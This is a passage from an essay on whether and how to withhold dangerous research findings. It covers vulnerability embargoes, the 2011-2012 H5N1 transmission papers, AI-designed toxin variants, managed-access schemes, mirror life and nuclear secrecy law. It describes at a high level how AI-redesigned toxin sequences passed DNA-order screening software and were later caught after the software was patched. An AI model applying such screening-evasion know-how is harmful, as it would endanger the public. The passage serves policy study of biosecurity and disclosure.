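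These cases probably make suppression look less effective than it is. People know about Jack's and the Tor researchers' withdrawals because both talks were already in a public programme. If an employer refuses permission before a researcher submits a proposal, or the researcher withdraws it before the programme is published, outsiders will rarely hear of it. The company involved has no reason to publicise it, and the researcher may have signed an agreement not to.

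Some of these quiet withdrawals presumably give a manufacturer a few months to finish a repair, as Jack's did. Others may remove the manufacturer's only deadline. If an employer cancels a talk and nobody sets a new date, the flaw can stay unrepaired for years, and the customers exposed to it won't know a talk was planned.

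## Withholding methods at biosecurity meetings

A manufacturer that gets a talk cancelled can still repair its product. When a virologist discovers how a flu virus might spread more easily, there is usually no manufacturer that can fix the problem. The closest equivalent to a patch is a vaccine, which normally takes years to develop. Even the Covid vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations, and most of the world waited longer for a dose.

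A software embargo ends when the fix is ready. An embargo is much less useful for a biological finding if no fix is coming, because there is no obvious date to wait for. Publication also does more lasting damage. The details of a software flaw can't be used against anyone who has installed the fix, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous may still work in twenty years. Biologists therefore argue less about when to publish than about which details to leave out and who should receive them privately.

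### Reporters at Asilomar and Harvard

The Asilomar conference, biology's most famous meeting about risk, kept very little from the public. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met in California to decide how experiments that combine DNA from different organisms could safely resume. Journalists could attend if they agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. This let the scientists change their minds during the meeting before the press reported their earlier views, and the public still got a full account within days.

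Asilomar is famous, but it offers limited precedent for withholding methods because its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. Explaining how an accident could happen helps a careless laboratory prevent one, so the participants had little reason to withhold technical details.

About 150 people met at Harvard on 10 May 2016 to discuss a project to synthesise a complete human genome. The organisers kept reporters out and asked participants not to contact the press or post on Twitter. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who had declined an invitation, and the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth objected publicly. They argued that people should not discuss in private whether to do something so important to everybody.

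One of the organisers, the geneticist George Church, explained that they had a paper awaiting publication and the journal did not want publicity beforehand. If so, they closed the meeting to satisfy a publisher, not to prevent misuse. The paper came out three weeks later, so the secrecy protected very little, and it gave people a reason to distrust the project before they had read the proposal. The organisers could have followed Asilomar's rule and asked reporters to hold their stories.

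### A bird flu talk in Malta

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, according to *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012). At the time, experts disagreed about whether the virus could ever spread easily from person to person.

On 12 September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a flu conference in Malta that his laboratory had produced a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. *What Really Happened in Malta This September*, a Scientific American article by a reporter who was there, describes an audience of hundreds. Fouchier called the virus very dangerous and argued that the experiments were worth doing because they showed that H5N1 could become airborne. He described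 the work in general terms but declined to identify the exact mutations.

Fouchier and colleagues had planned to withhold some details. Before the talk, they consulted the conference's organisers, their research partners and staff at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work. They had also submitted a paper to *Science* at about the same time. But the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on such research, had not yet seen the paper.

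The paper reached the first eight board members by courier on 12 October, a month after the talk, with instructions to destroy it after review. They also received a second paper, by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, whose team had separately made another flu virus that spread between ferrets. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the whole board then spent five and a half weeks considering the papers, including more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November it advised the journals to publish the conclusions but remove the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive. The board had never recommended such a restriction before.

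The board's members were unanimous, and their statement explaining why appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought that knowing the virus could adapt to mammals would help governments prepare, and that the basic result could convey this without the methods. They had no practical way to calculate the risk of misuse, but judged the possible harm to be unusually large. One member, Michael Osterholm, kept reminding people that information can't be taken back once it is released.

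By then hundreds of flu specialists had known for ten weeks that the experiment worked. CERT/CC warns that knowing a software flaw exists can be enough for a skilled person to find it, and the same applies here. Fouchier and colleagues made almost the same argument against redaction, saying that they had used no new methods and that other virologists could do similar work without reading their paper. Kawaoka's team had already succeeded by a different route, which also weakened the board's case.

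The review could have started years earlier. An NIH panel had asked for this kind of experiment in 2006, and a member of that panel later recalled that the possibility of misuse hardly came up. In 2007 the board had recommended that researchers and their institutions look for such risks at the start of a project, but the government did not require this until 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting to reconsider the two papers.

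### The part nobody could share

The board's plan depended on a system for giving the withheld details to the people who needed them. The journals said they would consider publishing shortened papers only if such a system existed, and the US government set out to build one.

It was very hard to identify everyone who needed to know the mutations. Fouchier and colleagues listed 16 countries and territories where H5N1 had recently infected people or animals, including China, Egypt, Indonesia and Iran. They added international reference laboratories, makers of vaccines and tests, and laboratories that already worked with related viruses. Withholding the mutations could lead scientists in this last group to create a dangerous variant by accident, because they wouldn't know what to avoid.

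Suppose only ten people in each of the 16 places had received the details, and each had a 1% chance of leaking them, the figure assumed earlier for members of an embargo. The chance of at least one leak would have been about 80%. Delaying a leak by a few months might have been enough if a vaccine had been on the way, but here the details had to stay secret indefinitely.

Politics made selective release even harder. Only in May 2011, after four years of negotiation, had countries agreed on a framework for sharing flu viruses with foreign laboratories in return for vaccines and other benefits. An Indonesian official who had sent samples abroad would now hear that Americans were deciding whether Indonesia could see the results. NIH director Francis Collins told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws also ruled out any quick system for selective release.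 Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said of the redaction plan, "The government hated it because they couldn't figure out how to do it."

On 20 January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year, in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had discussed a pause in announcing such results, so stopping the experiments themselves was a bigger concession. The pause did not affect the two papers that were already finished.

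The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, among them Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read both versions of each paper under tight security. According to the WHO report that the National Academies reprinted, they agreed that redaction was not workable for these two papers because health agencies urgently needed the information. They preferred full publication, but wanted the public to hear an explanation of the research first and experts to review its safety.

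### Twelve votes to six

In Geneva the researchers also explained that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Few people outside the two laboratories had known this, because few had seen the data. Fouchier had told hundreds of people the alarming part of the result in his Malta talk, while the details that would have put it in proportion stayed confidential. Anyone who withholds details to make a finding safer risks making it sound worse than it is. On 29 February Fouchier showed some of the data at a public meeting in Washington to correct the misunderstanding.

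The board met again on 29 and 30 March to read revised versions of the papers. Members heard from the researchers and health officials, and received a classified security briefing. Officials had concluded by then that no system for sharing redacted details was available, so the members had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all.

Members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which described a less virulent virus. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority argued that the revised papers did not appear to let anyone make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, and that knowing the mutations might help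 health agencies watch for danger in wild viruses. The majority also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States withheld health information.

The minority read the same data and thought someone could misuse Fouchier's paper in the near future. They also doubted that the benefits would arrive soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous one before it spread. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about virology and partly about how well health agencies worked, and a vote could not settle either question. Both agreed that governments badly needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people.

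Osterholm, who was on the losing side, complained in a letter to NIH that the presentations had been one-sided. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* quotes his complaint that ruling out redaction only "kicked the can down the road", since Fouchier had told the meeting about another finding that would raise the same problem. NIH rejected the criticism. The letter was private and the meeting closed, but *Science* and *Nature* had copies of the letter within days, so the existence of the new finding leaked before anyone had decided what to do about it.

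The Dutch government also treated sending the paper to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology, and told Fouchier to get a licence. He applied under protest and received it on 27 April. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right. According to the National Academies' timeline, Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's on 22 June, nine months after the talk.

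Nobody has publicly linked an attack to either paper. That is weak evidence that publishing them was wise, because a decision with a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe will almost always look fine afterwards. The stronger argument for publication is that the alternative available in March 2012 was to tell nobody, including the countries where the virus was killing people.

NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (November 2012) lists four warning signs that a future finding may need different treatment: a strain that could do substantial harm, a risk that is near, a lack of effective countermeasures, and a result that someone could misuse with little further information or skill. It covers talks and private conversations as well as papers. If Fouchier's institution had been able to apply the list before he went to Malta in 2011,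 the argument could have taken place before the audience heard anything. The draft doesn't include a system for sharing details, which the board left for later discussion.

### A drug company's exercise for a Swiss conference

The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, holds a regular conference on new technology that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, it asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines, to talk about misuse. The company's scientists later said they had never considered the possibility before. To prepare, they tested whether their software could design poisons. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidate molecules, including some known chemical weapons that were not in its training data.

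Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published a short account of the exercise in March 2022, leaving out details that would have helped somebody repeat it. They did not make any of the molecules. The conference had asked speakers to think about risks, and that request led to the sensitive finding as well as a place to present it. Organisers who make such requests should probably agree with speakers beforehand on how to handle any sensitive findings.

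Other chemists pointed out that a list of molecules is far from being a weapon. Someone still has to make the substance, and software often misjudges how toxic a molecule is. For the same reason, the withheld details may not have mattered much. The most useful thing a malicious chemist could learn from the article was that the idea works, and the authors could not warn anyone without saying so. They accepted that risk to reach other drug companies, most of which had presumably thought as little about misuse as they had.

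### How managed access works

A study that Microsoft began in 2023 finally produced the kind of system the board had wanted. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) describes how the Microsoft scientists Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, working with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to redesign a known toxin. They submitted the new sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all the sequences passed the checks.

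The team had done this for a workshop in October 2023 and brought a paper about it. Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the US National Security Council, told them they probably did not want to distribute the paper. They took his advice and started a confidential project with a small group of attendees to fix the problem. The workshop served as an early review, unlike the conference in Malta, which had been used for an announcement.

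This finding was unusual in biology because it exposed a flaw in software, which could be patched. The makers of the screening software spent about ten months improving it with the Microsoft team, which kept producing new test cases. The updated software caught almost all of the sequences that were most likely to be dangerous. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it isn't known how many would have been toxic. The patch also doesn't help when a DNA company doesn't screen its orders.

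The team waited until companies had widely adopted the patches, then had to decide how much to publish. *Science* rejected the team's first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent attackers from reproducing it. Redaction creates this difficulty for any journal, because reviewers and readers judge a result by whether they could repeat it, and the details they need would also help attackers.

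The solution was managed access, which means publishing a result while giving the dangerous details only to approved applicants. The paper appeared on 2 October 2025, and the sensitive material went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Under the terms described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, IBBIS holds the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries up to the software that ran the study. Scientists apply with their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.

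The arrangement has no fixed end. IBBIS can release material when the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. The promise to answer requests for decades depends on lasting funding, so Microsoft has paid for an endowment meant to keep the scheme running in perpetuity. But Microsoft employees did the research, so the company is paying the body that decides who may check it. Nothing suggests that this has influenced any decision, but a funder with no stake in the study would have been better.

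Timing made the scheme much easier to run than the one the board imagined in 2011. Most of the defenders who urgently needed the details were the makers of the screening software, and they already had them by the time anyone could apply. An accidental leak would also do less harm now than before the patches. The bird flu papers had neither advantage, so the success of this case is weak evidence of whether managed access would have worked for them.

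### Who gets let in

There is still little evidence on how managed access works in practice. No figures seem to be public on how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many it has turned away or how long applicants waited. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, is the best material from 2026. Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organisations that restrict, or had considered restricting, access to biological data or software, and then proposed a common set of rules for AI tools.

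Their framework separates two kinds of access. A user may download the whole model, which nobody can take back afterwards, or send requests to a copy that stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for suspicious use. Hosted access is less risky, so the checks are lighter:

| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
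| Low | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, if they also have a reason to use it | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| High | The same, if they have a specific project that needs it | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation and a reason to use it |

For the lightest check, an automated system might confirm the applicant's email address and someone might look up their institution. For a stricter check, staff might call the applicant, ask for a passport and look for publications. For a high-risk download, they would read the applicant's project plan and perhaps call a colleague who knows about the project. These measures resemble the checks DNA companies already run on customers. GISAID, a widely used database of flu genomes, has long required users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms.

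All this takes money and time. One of the six organisations, which Carter and Butchello do not name, had materials very like those of the Microsoft study. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to pay lawyers to write agreements and check export rules. It also wanted guidance on how strict to be, since no standard existed. Large institutions such as the US national laboratories were confident they could run a scheme, but foreign scientists may not want to depend on an American government laboratory for access.

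The applicants a gatekeeper wrongly refuses are unlikely to be a random sample. Several interviewees warned that the usual signs of legitimacy, such as a familiar university and a list of publications, favour established institutions in rich countries. Suppose that 1,000 genuine scientists and two impostors apply for some data, and that the checks catch 90% of impostors but wrongly reject 5% of genuine applicants. On average, the gatekeeper stops 1.8 impostors and turns away 50 scientists. This may be a good trade-off if the data could help start a pandemic, but it is a much worse one if most of the 50 work in the countries where new diseases tend to appear.

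The gatekeeper can reduce wrong refusals by having a person review unusual cases, as one interviewee recommended, and by letting applicants appeal. Publishing the number of refusals by country would at least show whether there was a pattern. Some scientists may never apply. One interviewee said researchers might not want to identify themselves because their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

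Restricting access can also delay defenders' work. Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, blocks certain keywords and sequences on its AI platform. Scientists can ask for an exemption, but a review may take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access* form. That wait is tolerable for a three-year project but not for a laboratory dealing with an outbreak, so a scheme needs a faster route for emergencies or a list of pre-approved users. CEPI, a foundation that pays for vaccine development, is planning managed access to its own set of pandemic tools. It may find this easier than most organisations would, because it already knows many of the scientists who would use them.

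Journals can also make it hard to withhold methods, because many require authors to release data and code. Several people Carter and Butchello interviewed had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back. *Science* made an exception for a well-known team at a rich company, in an arrangement that included an endowment. A doctoral student with a similar finding could not offer the same reputation or money, and might have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A shared repository that journals trusted would help her more than another set of principles.

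Even a fair and well-funded gatekeeper can control only its own copy of the withheld material. The Microsoft study used openly available design tools, so a capable team could repeat much of it after reading the published article. The WHO's experts made this objection to redaction in 2012, and better AI has strengthened it. Managed access is probably much more useful when the withheld part took years of laboratory work to produce than when a clever outsider could work it out in a week.

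### Warning about something that does not exist yet

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked researchers not to create mirror life, and chose to publicise the danger as widely as they could, in an article in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The group feared that immune systems might not recognise it and that natural predators could not control it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants.

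Nobody knew how to build a mirror cell, and the group thought it would take at least a decade, so openness was much safer than it had been with bird flu. A terrorist could do nothing with the warning in the near future, while the few laboratories that might have built a mirror cell first could change their plans at once. The biologist Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the warning, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. A confidential warning would have missed research funders and any laboratories the group had not heard of.

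The warning about mirror-image organisms drew attention to a possible weapon that few people had thought about, and some scientists considered the danger too speculative to justify restrictions. If the group was wrong, a ban could hold back useful research on mirror-image molecules, some of which may make longer-lasting drugs. The group tried to limit this risk by objecting only to whole organisms and the steps that lead directly to them. Scientists still disagree about where those steps begin.

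Scientists discussed the question publicly at a series of meetings in 2025, starting in February with a summit at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Others followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September. The Asilomar summit also covered AI, and one of its working groups wanted rules for each stage of a biological AI project, from access to the data to making the molecules, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. By contrast, the formal review of Fouchier's work in 2011 began when the paper was ready to print.

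The mirror life group could describe the danger at length because it had no working method to hide. If a laboratory had already made a mirror bacterium, that experiment would have been the most convincing evidence for the warning, and the group would have had to decide whether to withhold the methods, as the board did over bird flu.

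## Legal secrecy and nuclear meetings

In 1939 a few physicists feared that someone would build an atomic bomb, though, as with mirror life, nobody yet knew how. They kept the danger quiet and asked their colleagues to stop publishing. The agreement collapsed within weeks, but a second attempt in 1940 worked. After the war, the United States passed a law that treats some nuclear knowledge as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it.

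### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

At the start of 1939, physicists learned that a neutron, a particle found in the nuclei of atoms, could split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, thought that each split might release more neutrons, which would split more nuclei, and that this chain reaction might power a bomb. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports that when Szilard suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a possibility he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming it would happen.

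By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a fairly detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date showed who had been first, but the journals would not print them until publication was clearly safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. A rival group in Washington and leading British physicists also promised to cooperate.

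That left Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Szilard had written to Joliot on 2 February, proposing, as he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately. He added that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about the same research without mentioning secrecy. When no cable had come after several weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

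A cable did come on 31 March, and they replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because an American press release had already announced a similar result. Szilard explained that the release concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot decided to publish anyway, and on 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate that each split releases between three and four neutrons.

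Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the French refusal to a single American publication that went out before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart found other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group feared that somebody else would publish first and get the money for research on nuclear power. The French also doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. As far as they knew, the only people asking were two refugees with little standing at Columbia. A request from Fermi or Niels Bohr might have persuaded them.

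The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Germany, scientists wrote to two government ministries about it, and a British physicist decided to warn his government. Szilard had persuaded nearly every important laboratory to withhold such results, but the result became public because one refused.

### The committee that worked

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard withheld one of his own papers and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists who withheld their work, since they needed publications to establish themselves. The government committee he approached did nothing.

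In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that journal editors send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks of his letters to the editors, the committee controlled what American journals published on fission, although it had no legal authority to do so.

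The war made this much easier, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Breit's design was also better than Szilard's. Breit had to persuade a few editors instead of every laboratory, and an author who cooperated could still expect credit.

The most valuable result that Americans withheld was probably Fermi's measurement showing that carbon would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity later in 1940, got it wrong, and turned to a much scarcer material. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, is more cautious, judging that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for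 other reasons. The secrecy also misled allies, as French scientists who had escaped to England were committed to the scarcer material too, and the British followed their lead.

### How Flyorov read the silence

In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the war, looked through recent foreign journals. According to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter in the magazine *Physics Today*, he found no mention of fission in American, British or German publications. The subject had excited physicists everywhere, and he correctly inferred from its disappearance that the work had become secret. In April he wrote to Stalin about it.

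Flyorov's reasoning from the silence was sound, but his letter may have changed little because Soviet leaders had other clues. According to a published summary of a letter by Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet project, Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943 after prodding from his own scientists and reports from spies.

How much an observer can learn from silence depends on what else could explain it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign country has a secret bomb project. The chance that the country's journals stop publishing relevant research is 90% if it has a project and 5% if it doesn't. If the journals do stop, the observer should raise the estimate from 20% to about 82%. But if there were a 50% chance of their stopping without a project, perhaps because the physicists had all moved to radar work, the estimate should rise only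 to about 31%. These figures are invented, but a secret is probably safer when publications on a subject taper off gradually, or when harmless work on it keeps appearing.

Breit's committee let harmless papers through at first, but it is hard to know which papers are harmless. Two Berkeley physicists did not see the connection between their work and fission, and in June 1940 they published a result that was an essential step towards plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

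Conference organisers can make it easy to infer a secret from missing information, as Flyorov did. If a programme lists a talk on a particular brand of pacemaker and the talk then disappears without explanation, people will guess that somebody found a serious flaw in the device.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using that material to generate power, unless the government decided that publication was safe. Restricted Data is called "born secret" because, unlike other government secrets, it doesn't need an official to classify it. On a literal reading, a student who works out a weapon design from library books can't legally share it, even if she has never seen a government document.

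To receive Restricted Data, a person needs a clearance, which means that investigators have looked into her background and officials have judged her trustworthy. She also needs a reason to know that particular fact. A cleared engineer who works on cooling pumps has no right to read about warheads. The contrast with a voluntary label such as those in the Traffic Light Protocol is sharp:

| | Restricted Data | A voluntary label |
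|---|---|---|
| What makes it secret | The subject matter, from the start | The source's choice when sharing it |
| Who may receive it | People with a clearance and a need to know | Whoever the label allows |
| Does it bind people who never agreed to it? | Yes, according to the law | No |
| When does it end? | When the government declassifies the information | When the source says so |
| Penalty for a breach | Prison, and under the 1946 law even death in the worst cases | Usually loss of trust or future invitations |

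A journalist who never agreed to secrecy might still face prosecution for publishing Restricted Data. Because the law applies to everyone in the country, it also avoids the problem that ruined Szilard's plan, which was that people could decline to take part.

The 1946 Act did not bind other countries, however, and it damaged relations with Britain. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, but the Act cut Britain off from American nuclear information. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The two countries resumed close cooperation only after Congress amended the law in 1958.

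### Declassification for Geneva

Governments have also released nuclear secrets because a meeting was coming. In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Countries wanted to show their reactors and find customers for them, which was hard while the basic data were secret, so they declassified a great deal beforehand. Delegates compared measurements that their countries had made separately and in secret, and many of the results agreed closely, which meant that governments had been hiding numbers their rivals already had.

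A second Geneva conference followed in September 1958. Just before it opened, the United States and Britain lifted most of the secrecy around controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light nuclei. American, British and Soviet researchers found that they had tried similar machines and had similar trouble keeping the hot gas stable, which they might have learned years earlier if they had been free to talk.

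The conferences were one of several causes of the releases. President Eisenhower had wanted to promote civilian nuclear power since 1953, and each side in the Cold War hoped to impress neutral countries. But the conferences' fixed dates forced officials to decide what to release, just as a Black Hat talk forces a software maker to decide about a fix.

Openness also had a drawback, because some of what governments released in the 1950s concerned the chemistry of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is useful for both power and bombs. India used chemistry of this kind to obtain the plutonium for its nuclear test in 1974. Most of the other information was much more useful to power stations than to weapons designers, so the declassification was probably right overall, but governments could not withdraw the information they should have kept secret.

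### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training and no security clearance, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He worked out what he could from encyclopaedias, public reports, authorised tours of weapons plants, and scientists' answers to his questions. He wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb mainly kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons.

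The government saw a draft before publication and went to court. On 26 March Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts. He accepted that the article wasn't a set of instructions, but he thought it might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He could lift the order later if it proved to be a mistake, but he couldn't undo the harm if he wrongly allowed publication.

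The government gave information away by suing, because its claim that passages were Restricted Data indicated that Morland had got a good deal right. Four physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that the official statements filed in court revealed too much. The government declared their letter secret too, but newspapers printed it. The government had also declassified a weapons report by mistake, and a researcher working for the magazine's side found it on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos.

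Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected public documents about nuclear weapons, wrote a long letter on the subject to another senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day because the order against *The Progressive* no longer protected anything. Morland's article appeared in the magazine's November issue.

The appeals court had heard arguments only days earlier but never ruled, so it remains unsettled whether the government can lawfully use the "born secret" rule to silence someone who has worked things out from public sources. Officials may prefer to leave the question open, because the threat of prosecution still discourages people and a ruling might remove that threat.

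Morland needed months of travel and interviews. In *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a paper given at a nuclear conference in 2026, StJohn-Green warns that AI systems can now combine scattered public material to infer sensitive facts about a nuclear site. For example, a guard may have mentioned his shifts online, and a builder may have posted photographs of a new fence. Locking up the site's security plan does not stop someone from assembling part of it from such pieces.

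### What people may say at nuclear meetings today

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and helps states secure it, publishes advice on secrecy, but each state makes its own law. The current guide dates from 2015. A draft replacement, IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), recommends limiting access to people who need the information, listing everyone who has access, and setting legal penalties that can include fines and criminal punishment. GRS's *NST070*, a German page that tracks the revision, still lists the replacement as in development.

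The draft asks national authorities to consider issuing guidance on reviewing material before anyone presents it in public, for example in a conference talk. It also warns that a weakness in a minor system may reveal the same weakness in an important one. An engineer might describe a flaw in the card reader on a power station's canteen door, thinking it trivial, when the same model controls entry to the fuel store.

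The IAEA's call for papers for its *International Conference on Nuclear Security*, a meeting in Vienna in May 2024, is surprisingly mild about secrecy. Participants "are encouraged not to discuss any sensitive nuclear security information". The instructions to authors cover length, format and deadlines, but not secrecy. Registered participants received the papers, and the organisers planned to put the proceedings online.

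The main control comes before the meeting. A member state or invited organisation must designate every attendee, and authors must send their forms through official channels. A speaker from a nuclear regulator will normally have cleared the talk with her employer, whose secrets are at stake and who can discipline her. Her slides should therefore contain nothing dangerous by the time she reaches Vienna. Many speakers at DEF CON, by contrast, are independent and have no employer to clear their talks.

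More than 2,000 people from 142 countries registered for the conference. The IAEA's *Co-Presidents’ Report* (2024) states that participants discussed no sensitive information. That is plausible given the earlier checks, but there were 52 technical sessions, and organisers would be unlikely to announce a disclosure. In one session, ministers worked through two fictional emergencies, which let them discuss how their governments would respond without describing a real site's defences.

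The IAEA also holds meetings on computer security. GOV.SI's *Slovenian Expertise Presented at International Cyber Security Conference in the Nuclear World* (2026) describes the third, in May 2026, which brought together regulators, plant operators, researchers and companies.

Smaller workshops at the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a body in Vienna that trains people who protect nuclear sites, add the Chatham House Rule. WINS's *Countering Violent Extremism and the Insider Threat in the Nuclear Sector* (2019) says that discussions at all its events are unclassified and held under the Rule. The announcement of a 2026 course for people who run computer systems at nuclear facilities has the same terms, and WINS reserves the right to reject applicants. The ban on classified material protects the sites. Under the Rule, a manager can admit that her staff prop open a security door without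 other participants identifying her outside the meeting.

At a workshop on suppliers, WINS also let participants answer questions anonymously on keypads. This hides each person's answer from the others in the room, which the Rule cannot do. If 30 of 40 managers answer that they don't check their cleaning contractors, everyone learns how common the problem is without anyone having to be the first to admit it.

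### Why nuclear secrets held, when they did

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. Controls on material probably did more than secrecy to limit the spread of the bomb. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in the United States asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible, but they had no plutonium. Making it requires a reactor and a chemical plant, which are expensive and hard to hide.

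Scarce materials also made secrecy easier, because almost nobody could do the work without a government. The state owned the laboratories, employed the scientists or paid their employers, and decided who kept a clearance. A weapons physicist who revealed secrets could lose her job and any chance of another in the field, even if nobody prosecuted her. By contrast, someone who finds flaws in software may need only a laptop, and can change employers or work without one.

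Even these advantages did not stop spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had official approval and a real need to know. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. Fuchs acted from political conviction and accepted the risk of punishment. Need-to-know rules limit what one person can give away, but they limit it less for people at the centre of a project, who have to know a lot.

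The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data* (2021), argues that the American system of nuclear secrecy was not inevitable. Officials and scientists built it one decision at a time, often while disagreeing about what secrecy was for. Wellerstein is also sceptical of the popular idea that the bomb depended on a single secret. Weart's account supports his scepticism, since the bomb depended on a series of discoveries, about half of which had been published in journals by the spring of 1939.

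Successfully kept secrets are as hard to count in the nuclear field as in computer security. If keeping some weapon designs hidden for seventy years has delayed another country's programme, the evidence is probably still classified. Evidence of any secrets that officials are keeping for no good reason is probably classified too.

Officials have a reason to keep too much secret, because they may lose their careers for releasing something dangerous but will probably face no consequences for withholding something harmless. The IAEA's draft warns that excessive classification costs money, conflicts with transparency, and may lead engineers who can't see design information to build something less safe.

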